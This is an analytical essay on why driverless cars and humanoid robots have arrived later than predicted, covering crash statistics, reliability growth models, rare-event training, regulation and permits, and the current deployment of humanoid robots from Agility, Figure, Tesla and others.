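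The IIHS researchers had to clean their crash data extensively before comparing it, because companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged seemed serious enough for a person to report. This casts doubt on older comparisons. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that test cars averaged 42,017 miles between crashes from 2014 to 2017, compared with about 500,000 for conventional cars. If the same 22% applied to those early reports, the test cars would have averaged about 190,000 miles between crashes that serious, which is still worse than human drivers but by much less.

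Waymo's record also covers only some kinds of driving. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also use only roads the company has mapped in advance. The cars drove many of the miles with no passenger to injure, but this can't explain the fall in airbag crashes, because airbags open in empty cars too. No other company can claim a similar record, since IIHS found that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

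RAND was right that test-driving could not settle the question of safety before release. Waymo got its statistical proof from the service itself, which started in a few easy places and grew as the evidence improved. Before that, the company had to rely on weaker evidence such as simulations. In one, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Makers of other robots will probably have to gather evidence the same way, so their first few years of deployment will probably be slow.

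### How quickly does reliability improve?

Engineers often describe improvement with a power law:

failure rate = a × t^(−b)

Here t is accumulated experience (such as miles driven), a sets the initial failure rate, and b sets how fast it falls. This shape is plausible because common faults appear and get fixed first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less.

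Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times as much experience. The table starts from a fleet that has been driving for one year.

| b | Growth in experience needed | Further years at constant mileage | Further years if total mileage doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 99 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | About 2,150 times | About 2,150 | 11 |

Small differences in b therefore have a huge effect on the forecast date if the fleet's size is fixed, and a much smaller effect if the fleet grows exponentially. A forecaster who knows b but not how fast the fleet will grow can't say much about dates.

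*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) uses the formula to argue that cars able to drive anywhere could be decades away. Paul Perrone heads a company that makes autonomous vehicles, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. He set a at 0.01 failures per mile, multiplied by two deaths per fatal accident, and aimed for one death per 100 million miles. With b at 0.5, the cars need four trillion miles of experience, more than all American drivers cover in a year. With b at 0.3, they need about 10^21 miles, which would take American drivers over 300 million years.

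The algebra is correct, but the starting point is far too pessimistic. Perrone multiplied every failure by the number of deaths in a fatal accident, which treats every failure as fatal, so his curve starts at one death every 50 miles. Over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven, it gives about 660 deaths with b at 0.5 and about 23,000 with b at 0.3, while the real number is three or so at most. Waymo's cars had practised with safety drivers first, but the more favorable curve still gives about 500 deaths if the count starts after 20 million miles of practice.

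Perrone says that *a* must be fitted to real data, and he suggests 0.0001 for a mature system. Using that value in his example with *b* at 0.5 cuts the requirement from four trillion miles to 400 million, which Waymo could reach in 2027 at its present pace. His timeline also allows about 25 years for computers in cars to become a thousand times faster, because he assumes that the cars need to plan almost exactly around dozens of other road users. Waymo's cars already manage busy city streets without doing so. They don't drive everywhere, which is what Perrone was trying to forecast, but his dates depend on assumptions that the evidence now contradicts.

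Measuring b would be better. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) shows one way, by fitting failure curves to four companies' test reports in California and adjusting for how far the cars drove. The reports count disengagements, which are times when the automation switched off or the safety driver took over. Disengagements are plentiful, but their number depends partly on how nervous the safety driver was.

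Waymo's crashes also allow a rough estimate of b. An example on Waymo's website uses an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and the latest figures imply about 80 in 271.3 million. Under a power law, the total number of failures grows with t^(1 − b), so these two points give a b of about 0.36. With so few crashes, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.5. Other drivers' mistakes lower b, because better software can't prevent all of the crashes they cause. At 0.36, doubling the total mileage cuts the crash rate by 22%, which is useful but slow.

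All of these calculations also assume that the car stays the same, but engineers improve it by changing its software. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence can become out of date when a system or its surroundings change, so engineers should retest whatever a change affects. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software because it would otherwise have too few to analyse. This is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last, but a bad update could cause harm well before its effect was visible in a total of 271 million miles.

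### The curse of rarity

Rare situations are hard to find and hard for a machine to learn from. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) think the problem is that dangerous moments are extremely rare and each involves many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and the behavior of other people. They call this the curse of rarity and consider "long tail" an imprecise name for it, because the exact shape of the distribution hardly matters.

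A neural network learns by processing examples in batches, adjusting itself after each batch in the direction that would have improved its results. Suppose one example in a million contains a dangerous moment, and each batch has 1,000 examples. Then 999 batches in 1,000 contain nothing dangerous, so the network learns nothing from them about what to do in an emergency. When a dangerous example does appear, it causes a large adjustment that may suit only that example. Liu and Feng proved that, under certain assumptions, the random variation in these adjustments is at least a million times greater than it would be if the network learned from the dangerous moments alone. Common methods for handling unbalanced data work when ordinary examples outnumber rare ones by up to about a thousand to one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

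The problem also grows as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer close calls to learn from. This is another reason to expect early gains to come quickly and later ones slowly.

Liu and Feng describe three ways to deal with rare events. Companies can collect or simulate more of them and train mainly on those. They can also build models that reason better about unfamiliar situations, as people do. Most people need less than a hundred hours of practice to learn to drive. Finally, companies can avoid dangerous situations, for example by making cars drive defensively or putting sensors at the roadside.

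The curse of rarity is real, but less severe than it seemed in 2024. Liu and Feng wrote then that no self-driving car of this kind was commercially available, although Waymo was already selling rides. A large fleet reduces the problem directly. One human driver would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event less than once in a lifetime, but Waymo's fleet now encounters one about four times a week. Companies with only a few hundred robots get less of this benefit because they encounter far fewer rare events. General AI models have also become much better at interpreting unusual scenes.

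### How much does an error cost?

A machine that often fails harmlessly may be ready for sale before one that rarely fails but sometimes kills when it does. The acceptable failure rate is the loss an owner will tolerate per task divided by the cost of each failure. Suppose a robot does 200 tasks a day and its owner accepts $10 a day in damage, or five cents a task. The costs in this table are invented, and each row assumes that the robot makes only that kind of error.

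| Error | Cost | Acceptable failure rate | Time for one robot to prove it, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a plate | $5 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 days |
| Ruins an appliance | $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 months |
| Floods the kitchen | $50,000 | 1 in a million | 41 years |
| Seriously injures someone | $5 million | 1 in 100 million | 4,100 years |

Few people would accept an injury as a normal running cost, so the real standard for the last row is probably stricter. Even without a stricter standard, the required reliability varies by a factor of a million between errors that the same household robot could make.

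Designers can lower the requirement without making the robot smarter, for example by slowing it down. The energy in a collision rises with the square of the speed, so a vehicle moving at 10 miles an hour hits with a ninth of the energy it would have at 30. It also has more time to stop.

If a machine can stop safely, an error causes only a delay. A wheeled warehouse robot can halt when it meets a situation it can't handle, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't do so safely, and a two-legged robot may fall over if its power cuts out. Even when stopping is safe for one machine, it can cause harm if many in a fleet do it at once, as when Waymo's cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

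Remote assistance works in a similar way, provided that the machine can detect when it needs help. Pan and colleagues argue that a system which recognises its own uncertainty and passes the problem to a person has behaved reliably. If the parcel robot that fails 1% of the time can predict nine in ten of those failures and request help, its unassisted failure rate falls to 0.1%, the equivalent of fixing 900 kinds of odd parcel. It requests help about 1.8 times a day, and if each request takes five minutes, one person working an eight-hour shift could in theory support about 50 robots. If the robot were only 90% reliable without help, the same person could support about five, and the business might not survive. In practice, both cases would need more staff, because requests tend to arrive together.

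Narrowing the operating domain is often the most powerful way to raise reliability. If a warehouse sends every leaking, floppy or badly labelled parcel to a human worker, the robot may reach 99.9% reliability without any new software. But the warehouse then has to keep the human worker, and the robot's maker has a smaller market. Waymo made a similar trade when it began in sunny cities with wide roads. A technology can also reach paid service years before mass use this way, because the company first sells the part of the job that excludes rare situations.

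### Is driving a fair comparison?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in 2016 began betting that robotaxis would reach ten American cities by July 2023, still thinks people draw too broad a lesson from their delay. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. Most work depends less on vigilance. A software engineer can test a program before anyone uses it, and in many jobs exceptional moments are more often opportunities than dangers. On this view, driving is one of the worst guides to how soon machines will do other things.

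Christiano was thinking mainly of work done on computers, so his argument needs testing on physical jobs. It applies best to warehouses. If a robot picks the wrong item, a scanner can catch the mistake before the box leaves the building, and if it drops something, it can try again. Few errors cost more than a few dollars, people can stay out of the robot's way, and a worker can take over the difficult items. A success rate of 99% may be good enough to make money, and a two-day trial can show that the robot achieves it.

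Factories are less forgiving of errors because one station's failure can stop the whole assembly line. If a line has 50 robots and each does its job correctly on 99.9% of cars, the chance that a car gets through without any failure is 0.999^50, or about 95%. At 60 cars an hour, the line stops about three times an hour. No one is in danger, but the plant loses money at every stop. General Motors had this problem at Hamtramck in the 1980s. Factories can reduce the problem a great deal by keeping a stock of half-finished parts between stations, so that one can stop without stopping the next, and by inspecting the work afterwards. Drivers have no similar safeguards.

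Household tasks differ widely in how much harm a mistake can do. Folding laundry fits Christiano's argument, since a badly folded shirt does no harm and the owner can see it. Carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler is more like driving, because it almost always goes smoothly but the rare mistake can't be undone. Nobody checks the work before a mistake can hurt someone, and people at home, unlike factory workers, haven't had safety training.

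A general-purpose robot has to meet the safety standard of the most dangerous task it is allowed to do. If a million homes each had a robot doing 50 tasks a day, a rate of one serious accident per billion tasks would mean one about every 20 days. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was no higher would take three billion tasks without a serious accident. A trial in 1,000 homes would take 164 years to reach that total, while a million homes would take two months. Robot makers would be in the same position as carmakers at the time of RAND's calculation, unable to prove their robots safe without first selling a great many of them.

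Makers of home robots can avoid much of this difficulty by selling a robot that does less. A slow, light machine that folds clothes and loads the dishwasher, and stays away from the cooker and the stairs, doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as a car. Christiano's objection is therefore a good reason to expect such a robot earlier than the history of driverless cars would suggest, but it gives much less support to a founder's promise of a robot that can do everything in the house.

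## How much of the delay came from regulation?

A machine that is safe enough for its job may still have to wait for regulators to approve it. When Musk promised driverless taxis for 2020, he added that Tesla wouldn't have regulatory approval everywhere. If regulation were the main cause of delay, driverless services should have appeared soon after they became legal, and much sooner in places that legalised them early than in places that legalised them late.

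### Arizona and California

Arizona regulated self-driving cars lightly. In August 2015 its governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support testing, though a licensed person still had to monitor each vehicle, according to the US Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Companies needed no special permit, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016). By late 2017 Waymo was testing cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driving seat. On 1 March 2018 Ducey expressly allowed cars with nobody inside and required only a written statement that the car met the legal requirements, according to the Department of Energy summary.

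California moved more slowly. A 2012 law required its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for the testing and public use of self-driving cars. Rules for tests with a driver took effect in September 2014. The DMV published its first draft of rules for driverless cars in December 2015, revised it several times and could issue permits from 2 April 2018, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*.

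| | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| State expressly allows cars with nobody at the wheel | March 2018 | April 2018 |
| First driverless testing permit | None needed | October 2018 (Waymo) |
| Public can pay for a driverless ride | October 2020 (Waymo) | June 2022 (Cruise) |
| Gap between permission and public service | 31 months | 50 months |

Regulation is hard to blame for Arizona's 31-month delay, because Waymo already had a state permit to run a ride-hailing service when Ducey signed the order. It began carrying a few hundred selected riders without a driver in the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). In 2020, before the public launch, only 5 to 10% of its rides were driverless (Waymo, 2020). The pandemic may account for a few months of the delay. The rest must come from the technology, the company's caution and the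 cost of running the service.

California's rules added to the delay, and we can measure some of it. A company that wanted to sell rides needed one permit from the DMV and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Cruise had applied to the DMV by May 2021 and got its permit on 30 September. The permit limited its cars to 30 miles an hour and allowed service only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. (California DMV, 2021). Cruise applied to the CPUC on 5 November and waited until 2 June 2022, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The two waits add up to at least eleven and a half months, or about a quarter of the 50 months.

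Waymo's case gives even less support to the claim that rules were the main obstacle. Waymo got California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 but didn't ask the commission for permission to charge for driverless rides until December 2022, more than four years later. The commission then took eight months to approve the request. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), Waymo could already carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver during those months, but it couldn't charge them for the rides.

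These waits could understate the effect of the rules. The commission offered no permit for paid driverless rides until November 2020, so a company that was ready in 2019 could not have applied. Companies may also put off an application they expect to be slow or expensive. But San Francisco is a harder place to drive than the suburbs of Phoenix, so driverless service would probably have come later to California even under Arizona's rules.

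Texas is a useful check on the effect of regulation because it legalised driverless cars in September 2017, before either of the other states, and didn't require a state permit. The public could first pay for a driverless ride there 63 months later, in December 2022, when Cruise opened in Austin. That gap is longer than California's.

### State laws and the missing federal law

The number of state laws on automated vehicles grew quickly, and Agrawal and colleagues found that by July 2022 all but seven states had passed a law or issued an order. Many of these only created a task force or dealt with insurance. Nineteen states had laws about testing, and the researchers infer that more than half the states did not permit it. They call the lack of a consistent framework, especially a federal one, the most critical barrier to deployment.

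That inference is wrong, because a state without a testing law hasn't necessarily banned tests. Google tested its cars in California in 2010, before the state had such a law, and Agrawal and colleagues themselves report that this was legal because a safety driver was present. Their argument works better for private cars than for taxis, because people who buy a car expect to drive it in other states, while a taxi company can operate under one state's rules.

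Federal standards were written for cars with controls for a human driver, and a manufacturer can get exemptions for only 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set national rules and raised the limit to 100,000. It stalled in the Senate, and later bills also failed for years. By July 2026 the Trump administration was writing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

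The failure in Congress made little difference to Waymo, whose cars have steering wheels and pedals, but it mattered more to Zoox, whose taxis have neither. Zoox began giving free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, so the wait for federal permission to charge delayed its paid service by up to eleven months.

California's ban on heavy driverless trucks, which lasted until 28 April 2026, is the clearest case of regulation delaying deployment. Aurora had started driverless freight in Texas in May 2025, so the ban kept a working technology out of California for about a year. The rules that lifted the ban also require a company to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to sell a service with cars, or ten times as many with heavy trucks (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize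 Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would finish each phase in 25 days, so the requirement wouldn't delay a serious company much. It is also far below the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, so meeting it doesn't prove that a car is safe.

Permits can still take longer than well-informed people expect. In April 2018, a forecasting tournament run with the Wharton School included a question on how many companies would hold California's driverless testing permit by 1 July. Forecasters knew that two applications were under review, and they gave a probability of about 70% that between one and three companies would hold the permit. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, records that no company held it by that date.

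### What happens after an accident

Regulators have caused more disruption by stopping services than by refusing to let them start. Most of the stoppages followed an error by the machine.

On 18 March 2018, less than three weeks after Arizona's permissive order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped its tests everywhere, and Governor Ducey suspended the company's permission to test in Arizona eight days after the crash. The investigators listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors, so light regulation may have helped cause the interruption in testing.

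San Francisco had objected to the driverless services, and its transport agency, SFMTA, pointed to more than 50 occasions when driverless cars had driven over fire hoses or otherwise got in the way of emergency crews. On 2 October 2023, less than two months after the commission had let Cruise expand its paid service in the city, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later.

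The third company was Waymo. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled its software and returned to the freeways on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction closure, and around the same time one appeared to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The order will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

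| Incident | Who stopped what | Length of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Uber stopped all tests, then Arizona suspended it | Nine months until tests resumed in Pittsburgh; Uber never resumed them in Arizona |
| Cruise, October 2023 | California suspended driverless permits, then Cruise stopped nationwide | Permanent: General Motors stopped funding the taxis after nearly 14 months |
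| Waymo, May 2026 | Waymo stopped freeway rides | About ten weeks |
| Waymo, November 2026 | California barred freeway driving, then Waymo stopped it elsewhere | Open: 24 days by 5 December |

Companies often suspended more of their operations than the law required. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that California's order covered only that state, but Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it used them. Not all of this lost time should count as regulatory delay, because even without a regulator, Uber and Cruise would have faced lawsuits, frightened passengers and worried investors.

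But regulation does make errors more consequential, especially those that hurt nobody. The cars that entered the closure on 5 November hit no one. If a harmless wrong turn into a construction site can close the freeways to the whole fleet, the company needs a much lower failure rate before it can rely on the service.

The damage mostly stayed with the company that made the error. Waymo kept operating in Arizona after the Uber death. In early 2024, while Cruise was suspended, the commission took 42 days to approve an expansion of Waymo's service. California's penalties have also become more precise. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, or how many it runs, and the November order left Waymo's city service running. An accident therefore threatens one founder's predicted date more than it threatens a forecast for the whole industry.

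### Approval before service

In aviation, by contrast, a company that wants to carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft generally has to get the design approved first, then get further approvals to manufacture it and to run an airline. Regulators had no ready category for many electric air taxis, which take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its approach to certifying them in 2022 and did not finish the rules for pilots and operations until October 2024.

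EHang's small pilotless aircraft took about four years to go from application to permission for commercial flights, even with a supportive government. China's regulator accepted the application in early 2021, approved the design in October 2023 and let operators sell flights in 2025.

Delivery drones are a mixed case. Zipline's drones were working in Rwanda in October 2016, but the company didn't get the FAA's certificate to operate as an air carrier until June 2022. American rules probably explain much of that gap, although Rwanda's hospitals also needed the service more. Amazon got the same kind of certificate in August 2020 but took 28 months to start drone deliveries to American customers. It still needed other permissions for particular places and flights, but the long wait after the main approval looks more like Waymo's in Arizona.

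Requiring approval before paid service begins affects both the length of the delay and how service grows afterward. If a machine will be ready in T years and approval takes another A years, service begins after T + A years. If approval can run alongside development, service begins when the slower of the two finishes. In both cases, there is no paid service until the final approval, after which service may grow quickly.

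A refusal can also add the time needed for a whole new application. If each application takes two years and has a 50% chance of success, and companies reapply until they succeed, half get approval in two years but the average wait is four. By contrast, a service that can start at once but has a 30% chance each year of a six-month suspension loses an average of 0.15 years, or a little under two months, per year of operation. Some companies will lose no time and a few will lose the whole business, as Cruise did, but the typical deployment date will change little.

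Regulation also makes it harder for an aircraft maker to change an approved design, since the regulator may have to examine the change. The maker therefore can't rely on learning from rare events in service, the way Waymo did, and has to find more of them in tests and simulations.

### Which rules apply to robots?

American robot makers are in much the same position as car companies were in Arizona in 2018. No federal agency has to approve a humanoid robot before a factory buys it. Employers have a general duty to keep workers safe, and many rely on ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. One part of the standard covers the robot, and the other covers the whole installation, including guards, tools and the people nearby. The 2025 revision includes guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

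The standard suits a robot arm bolted to the floor, which is usually safe once its power is cut. A two-legged robot, however, may fall on somebody after an emergency stop. ISO is still writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively. These robots are legal without it, but a factory's safety manager or insurer has no agreed test for them, so it is simplest to keep people away from the robot. The lack of a standard should therefore delay humanoids that work next to people more than those that work behind a barrier.

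Home robots face even fewer checks before sale in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous product, but it doesn't license robots in advance. ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, is voluntary. Home robots will probably follow the same pattern as driverless cars, with an easy start and then suspensions or recalls after accidents.

Europe is stricter. Its Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to machines for workplaces and homes. Makers can still certify most machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess any system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A maker might avoid this assessment by giving the robot a conventional controller that limits its speed and force. Avoiding it is harder for a humanoid whose balance depends on a neural network, because balance is arguably a safety function if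 a fall could injure someone. Nobody knows yet how strictly the assessors will interpret the rule or how long they will take.

China's government has concentrated on getting robots built. In 2023 its industry ministry published guidelines that called for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027, and local governments have since paid for factories, training centres and investment funds. The ministry has also set up a committee to write technical standards. These policies are a good reason to expect more robots sooner, but it is less clear that they make robots useful. In November 2025 China's own planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. The policies are also a weak reason to expect robots to work unsupervised sooner, since Japan's Fifth Generation computing project had a ministry's backing, a budget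 and a ten-year deadline and still fell short of its main goals.

A forecaster should lengthen a forecast when the law forbids a service or requires approval first, but only by the time a finished machine would spend waiting for permission. Measured waits have been seven or eight months for California's passenger permit, up to eleven months for Zoox's right to charge, and several years for a new kind of aircraft. The European assessment also requires a wait, probably at the shorter end of this range. Powers to suspend, restrict or recall machines already in use should mainly widen the range of forecast dates and add some probability that a particular company never returns. Voluntary standards justify a small adjustment, mostly for robots that work close to people. American regulation is therefore little reason to move Musk's date for the first outside deliveries of Optimus, and it would be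 a poor explanation if he missed that date.

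## How closely do today's robots resemble the earlier cases?

No American agency has to approve a humanoid robot before a factory buys one, so sales depend mostly on what the robot can do. By late 2026, humanoids could do a lot in videos and company tests but did very little paid work without someone watching them.

### Robots built and robots at work

Shipments can overstate how many robots are doing useful work. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He thinks that only the low thousands are actually working and that most of the others are for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000 shipments that year, so the total is uncertain. If Zhou is right, fewer humanoids were working worldwide in 2025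 than the 7,000 robot arms that Hunt and Hunt estimated were in American factories in 1982.

The table covers the best-known makers. The 2025 figures for the Chinese companies are Omdia's, except that Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500.

| Company | Robots built or shipped | What most of them do | Paid work with nobody watching each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility, US | Three at its main customer | Carry plastic boxes in warehouses | Apparently, on a tiny scale |
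| Figure, US | More than 350 of its latest model built | Tests, including one at BMW | None confirmed |
| Tesla, US | Several hundred built a week by August 2026 | Internal testing and data collection | None for outside customers |
| Boston Dynamics, US | Shipping to its owner, Hyundai; no count | Preparation for factory work | None confirmed |
| 1X, US and Norway | On sale to households; no count | Chores, with help from remote operators | None confirmed |
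| AgiBot, China | About 5,200 shipped in 2025 | Data collection, reception work and shows, with some factory work | Unclear |
| Unitree, China | 4,200 to 5,500 shipped in 2025 | Research, teaching and shows | Apparently little |
| UBTech, China | About 1,000 shipped in 2025 | Factory trials and data collection | Unclear |

Agility has been selling its robots' work for longer than its rivals. Its robot, Digit, began carrying boxes for pay in a Georgia warehouse in 2024, in an area closed to people. The company joined the stock market on 5 November 2026 and now has to publish its accounts. According to a summary by Nexithon Technologies, Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that time. That is enough to pay about seven warehouse workers at $25 an hour for those six months. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots in 2027, but the buyer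 has ties to the company, so the order is weaker evidence of demand.

Figure's best-known job was at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that during a ten-month pilot in 2025, Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation. That is about 72 parts an hour, over roughly the number of hours a full-time employee works in seven months. BMW added safety barriers around the work. In June 2026, BMW announced that Figure was demonstrating its next model in a new job at the same plant (BMW Group, 2026). BMW also planned a separate pilot in Leipzig with a humanoid from the technology company Hexagon. BMW is clearly interested in these robots, but it is still running trials.

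Tesla makes many more robots than Figure and keeps them. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Most of these robots were for testing and data collection, and they did only simple, repetitive tasks. Tesla's third-quarter accounts gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, according to 易, and *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) notes that Musk gave no robot count in December either. Boston Dynamics is also supplying its own corporate group. Electrek reports that the company is shipping its Atlas robot to Hyundai factories, but under Hyundai's published plan, Atlas will start regular production work only in 2028.

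The Chinese makers ship more robots, mostly to buyers who don't need them to do a job reliably. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, admitted around the time of the company's stock-market listing in August 2026 that practical use would take longer. UBTech is closer to factory use. One of its executives told the Financial Times early in 2026 that its robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. Several of UBTech's largest orders came from data-collection centres, where people steer robots through tasks to record training examples, so part of the demand for humanoids comes from efforts to make them useful.

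Robots in private homes are further behind. 1X advertises its NEO robot for $20,000, or $499 a month, and Salvador notes that owners can book a remote expert for tasks the robot hasn't learned. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes an operator in a virtual-reality headset who controls the robot. Waymo's remote staff advise a car that drives itself, but this operator does the chore, so a household that relies on the service is in effect hiring a remote worker.

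Investors are funding humanoid robots without waiting for customers. Funding roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, although the annual State of AI report had predicted that it would trail off. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* admits that the funding forecast was wrong but says the forecasters may still be right about customer demand. They now want to see contract renewals and figures on how often people have to intervene, neither of which an order book shows.

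### Hands, wear and batteries

Lambert reports that when an analyst on Tesla's October call asked which parts of Optimus were still changing, an engineer named the hand and the custom gears. The 1X robot shows why hands are so difficult. Its maker lists 22 powered joints in each hand and 31 in the rest of the body (Mchunu, 2026, *1X NEO Review (2026)*), so more than half of the joints are in the hands, where there is the least room for motors. 1X moves the fingers with cords called tendons. Its latest hands also have touch sensors and can control their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thinks the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

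Musk also said on the call that a robot's fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant friction, and that they can't heal as human skin does. He said Tesla had to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

How quickly its hands wear out could decide whether Tesla's Optimus robot makes money. Particle News' *Tesla pushes back Optimus design freeze* repeats a 2025 claim by the Chinese outlet LatePost that each hand cost more than $6,000 and lasted only about six weeks of practice at sorting parcels. At that rate, two hands cost about $2,000 a week, which is about $12 an hour if the robot works around the clock or $50 an hour if it works a 40-hour week, not counting the rest of the robot. The claim came from one supplier, and the figure may be out of date because Tesla has since changed the hand. According to Tangermann, Tesla's current solution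 is a glove with touch sensors that staff can replace quickly.

Optimus also has no existing supply chain. Musk said none of its roughly 10,000 distinct parts had been mass-produced before, according to UNN's *Tesla again postponed the presentation of the Optimus V3 robot*. Waymo, in contrast, could buy a finished Jaguar and add its sensors.

Batteries are a smaller problem. NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts about four hours, so the robot uses about 210 watts on average. Four hours is plenty for a household, but a robot working day and night would need six charges a day. A factory can buy spare robots or spare batteries, and UBTech has a model that changes its own battery in a few minutes. These solutions cost money, but battery life shouldn't delay deployment by years.

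### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but robots have no comparable record of how to handle objects. In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the shortfall in robot data the "100,000-year data gap".

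Goldberg thought each obvious way to close the gap had a flaw. People can steer robots by remote control, but eight hours of their work produces only eight hours of data. Online videos of people using their hands are plentiful, but they don't show exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions or how hard they pressed. Simulation works well for walking and acrobatics but much less well for handling objects.

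Tesla collected driving data from millions of customers' cars, but it has no such fleet of robots. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy, after they learn the basics from factory staff, paid demonstrators and internet videos. If 20,000 robots practised around the clock, they would accumulate 100,000 years of experience in five years. But if their hands wore out as fast as LatePost claimed, replacing them would cost Tesla about $2 billion a year, so collecting this data would be expensive without more durable hands.

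Figure is trying to get around this by recording people. Its dataset, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At that rate it would take 48 years to reach 100,000 years of experience, or about five if the rate doubled every year. An hour of watching someone cook isn't the same as an hour of reading, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale, but they suggest that the gap could close within a decade if human recordings turn out to be good enough.

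Goldberg proposed a different remedy, in which engineers use conventional methods to make a robot useful at one narrow job, sell it, and let it collect data while it earns money. His examples were Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company he co-founded. Agility's box-carrying robots are closer to this plan than Tesla's academy is.

### Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published the most informative test so far of whether human recordings are good enough. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running Helix 2.5, a robot foundation model (a large neural network that learns from broad data and then adapts to particular tasks). The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere but had never been in these homes or seen these towels, toys and bedclothes. For comparison, Figure trained a second version without the Index recordings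 but otherwise the same. 박 (2026) gives the counts in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Both pillows and the top of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
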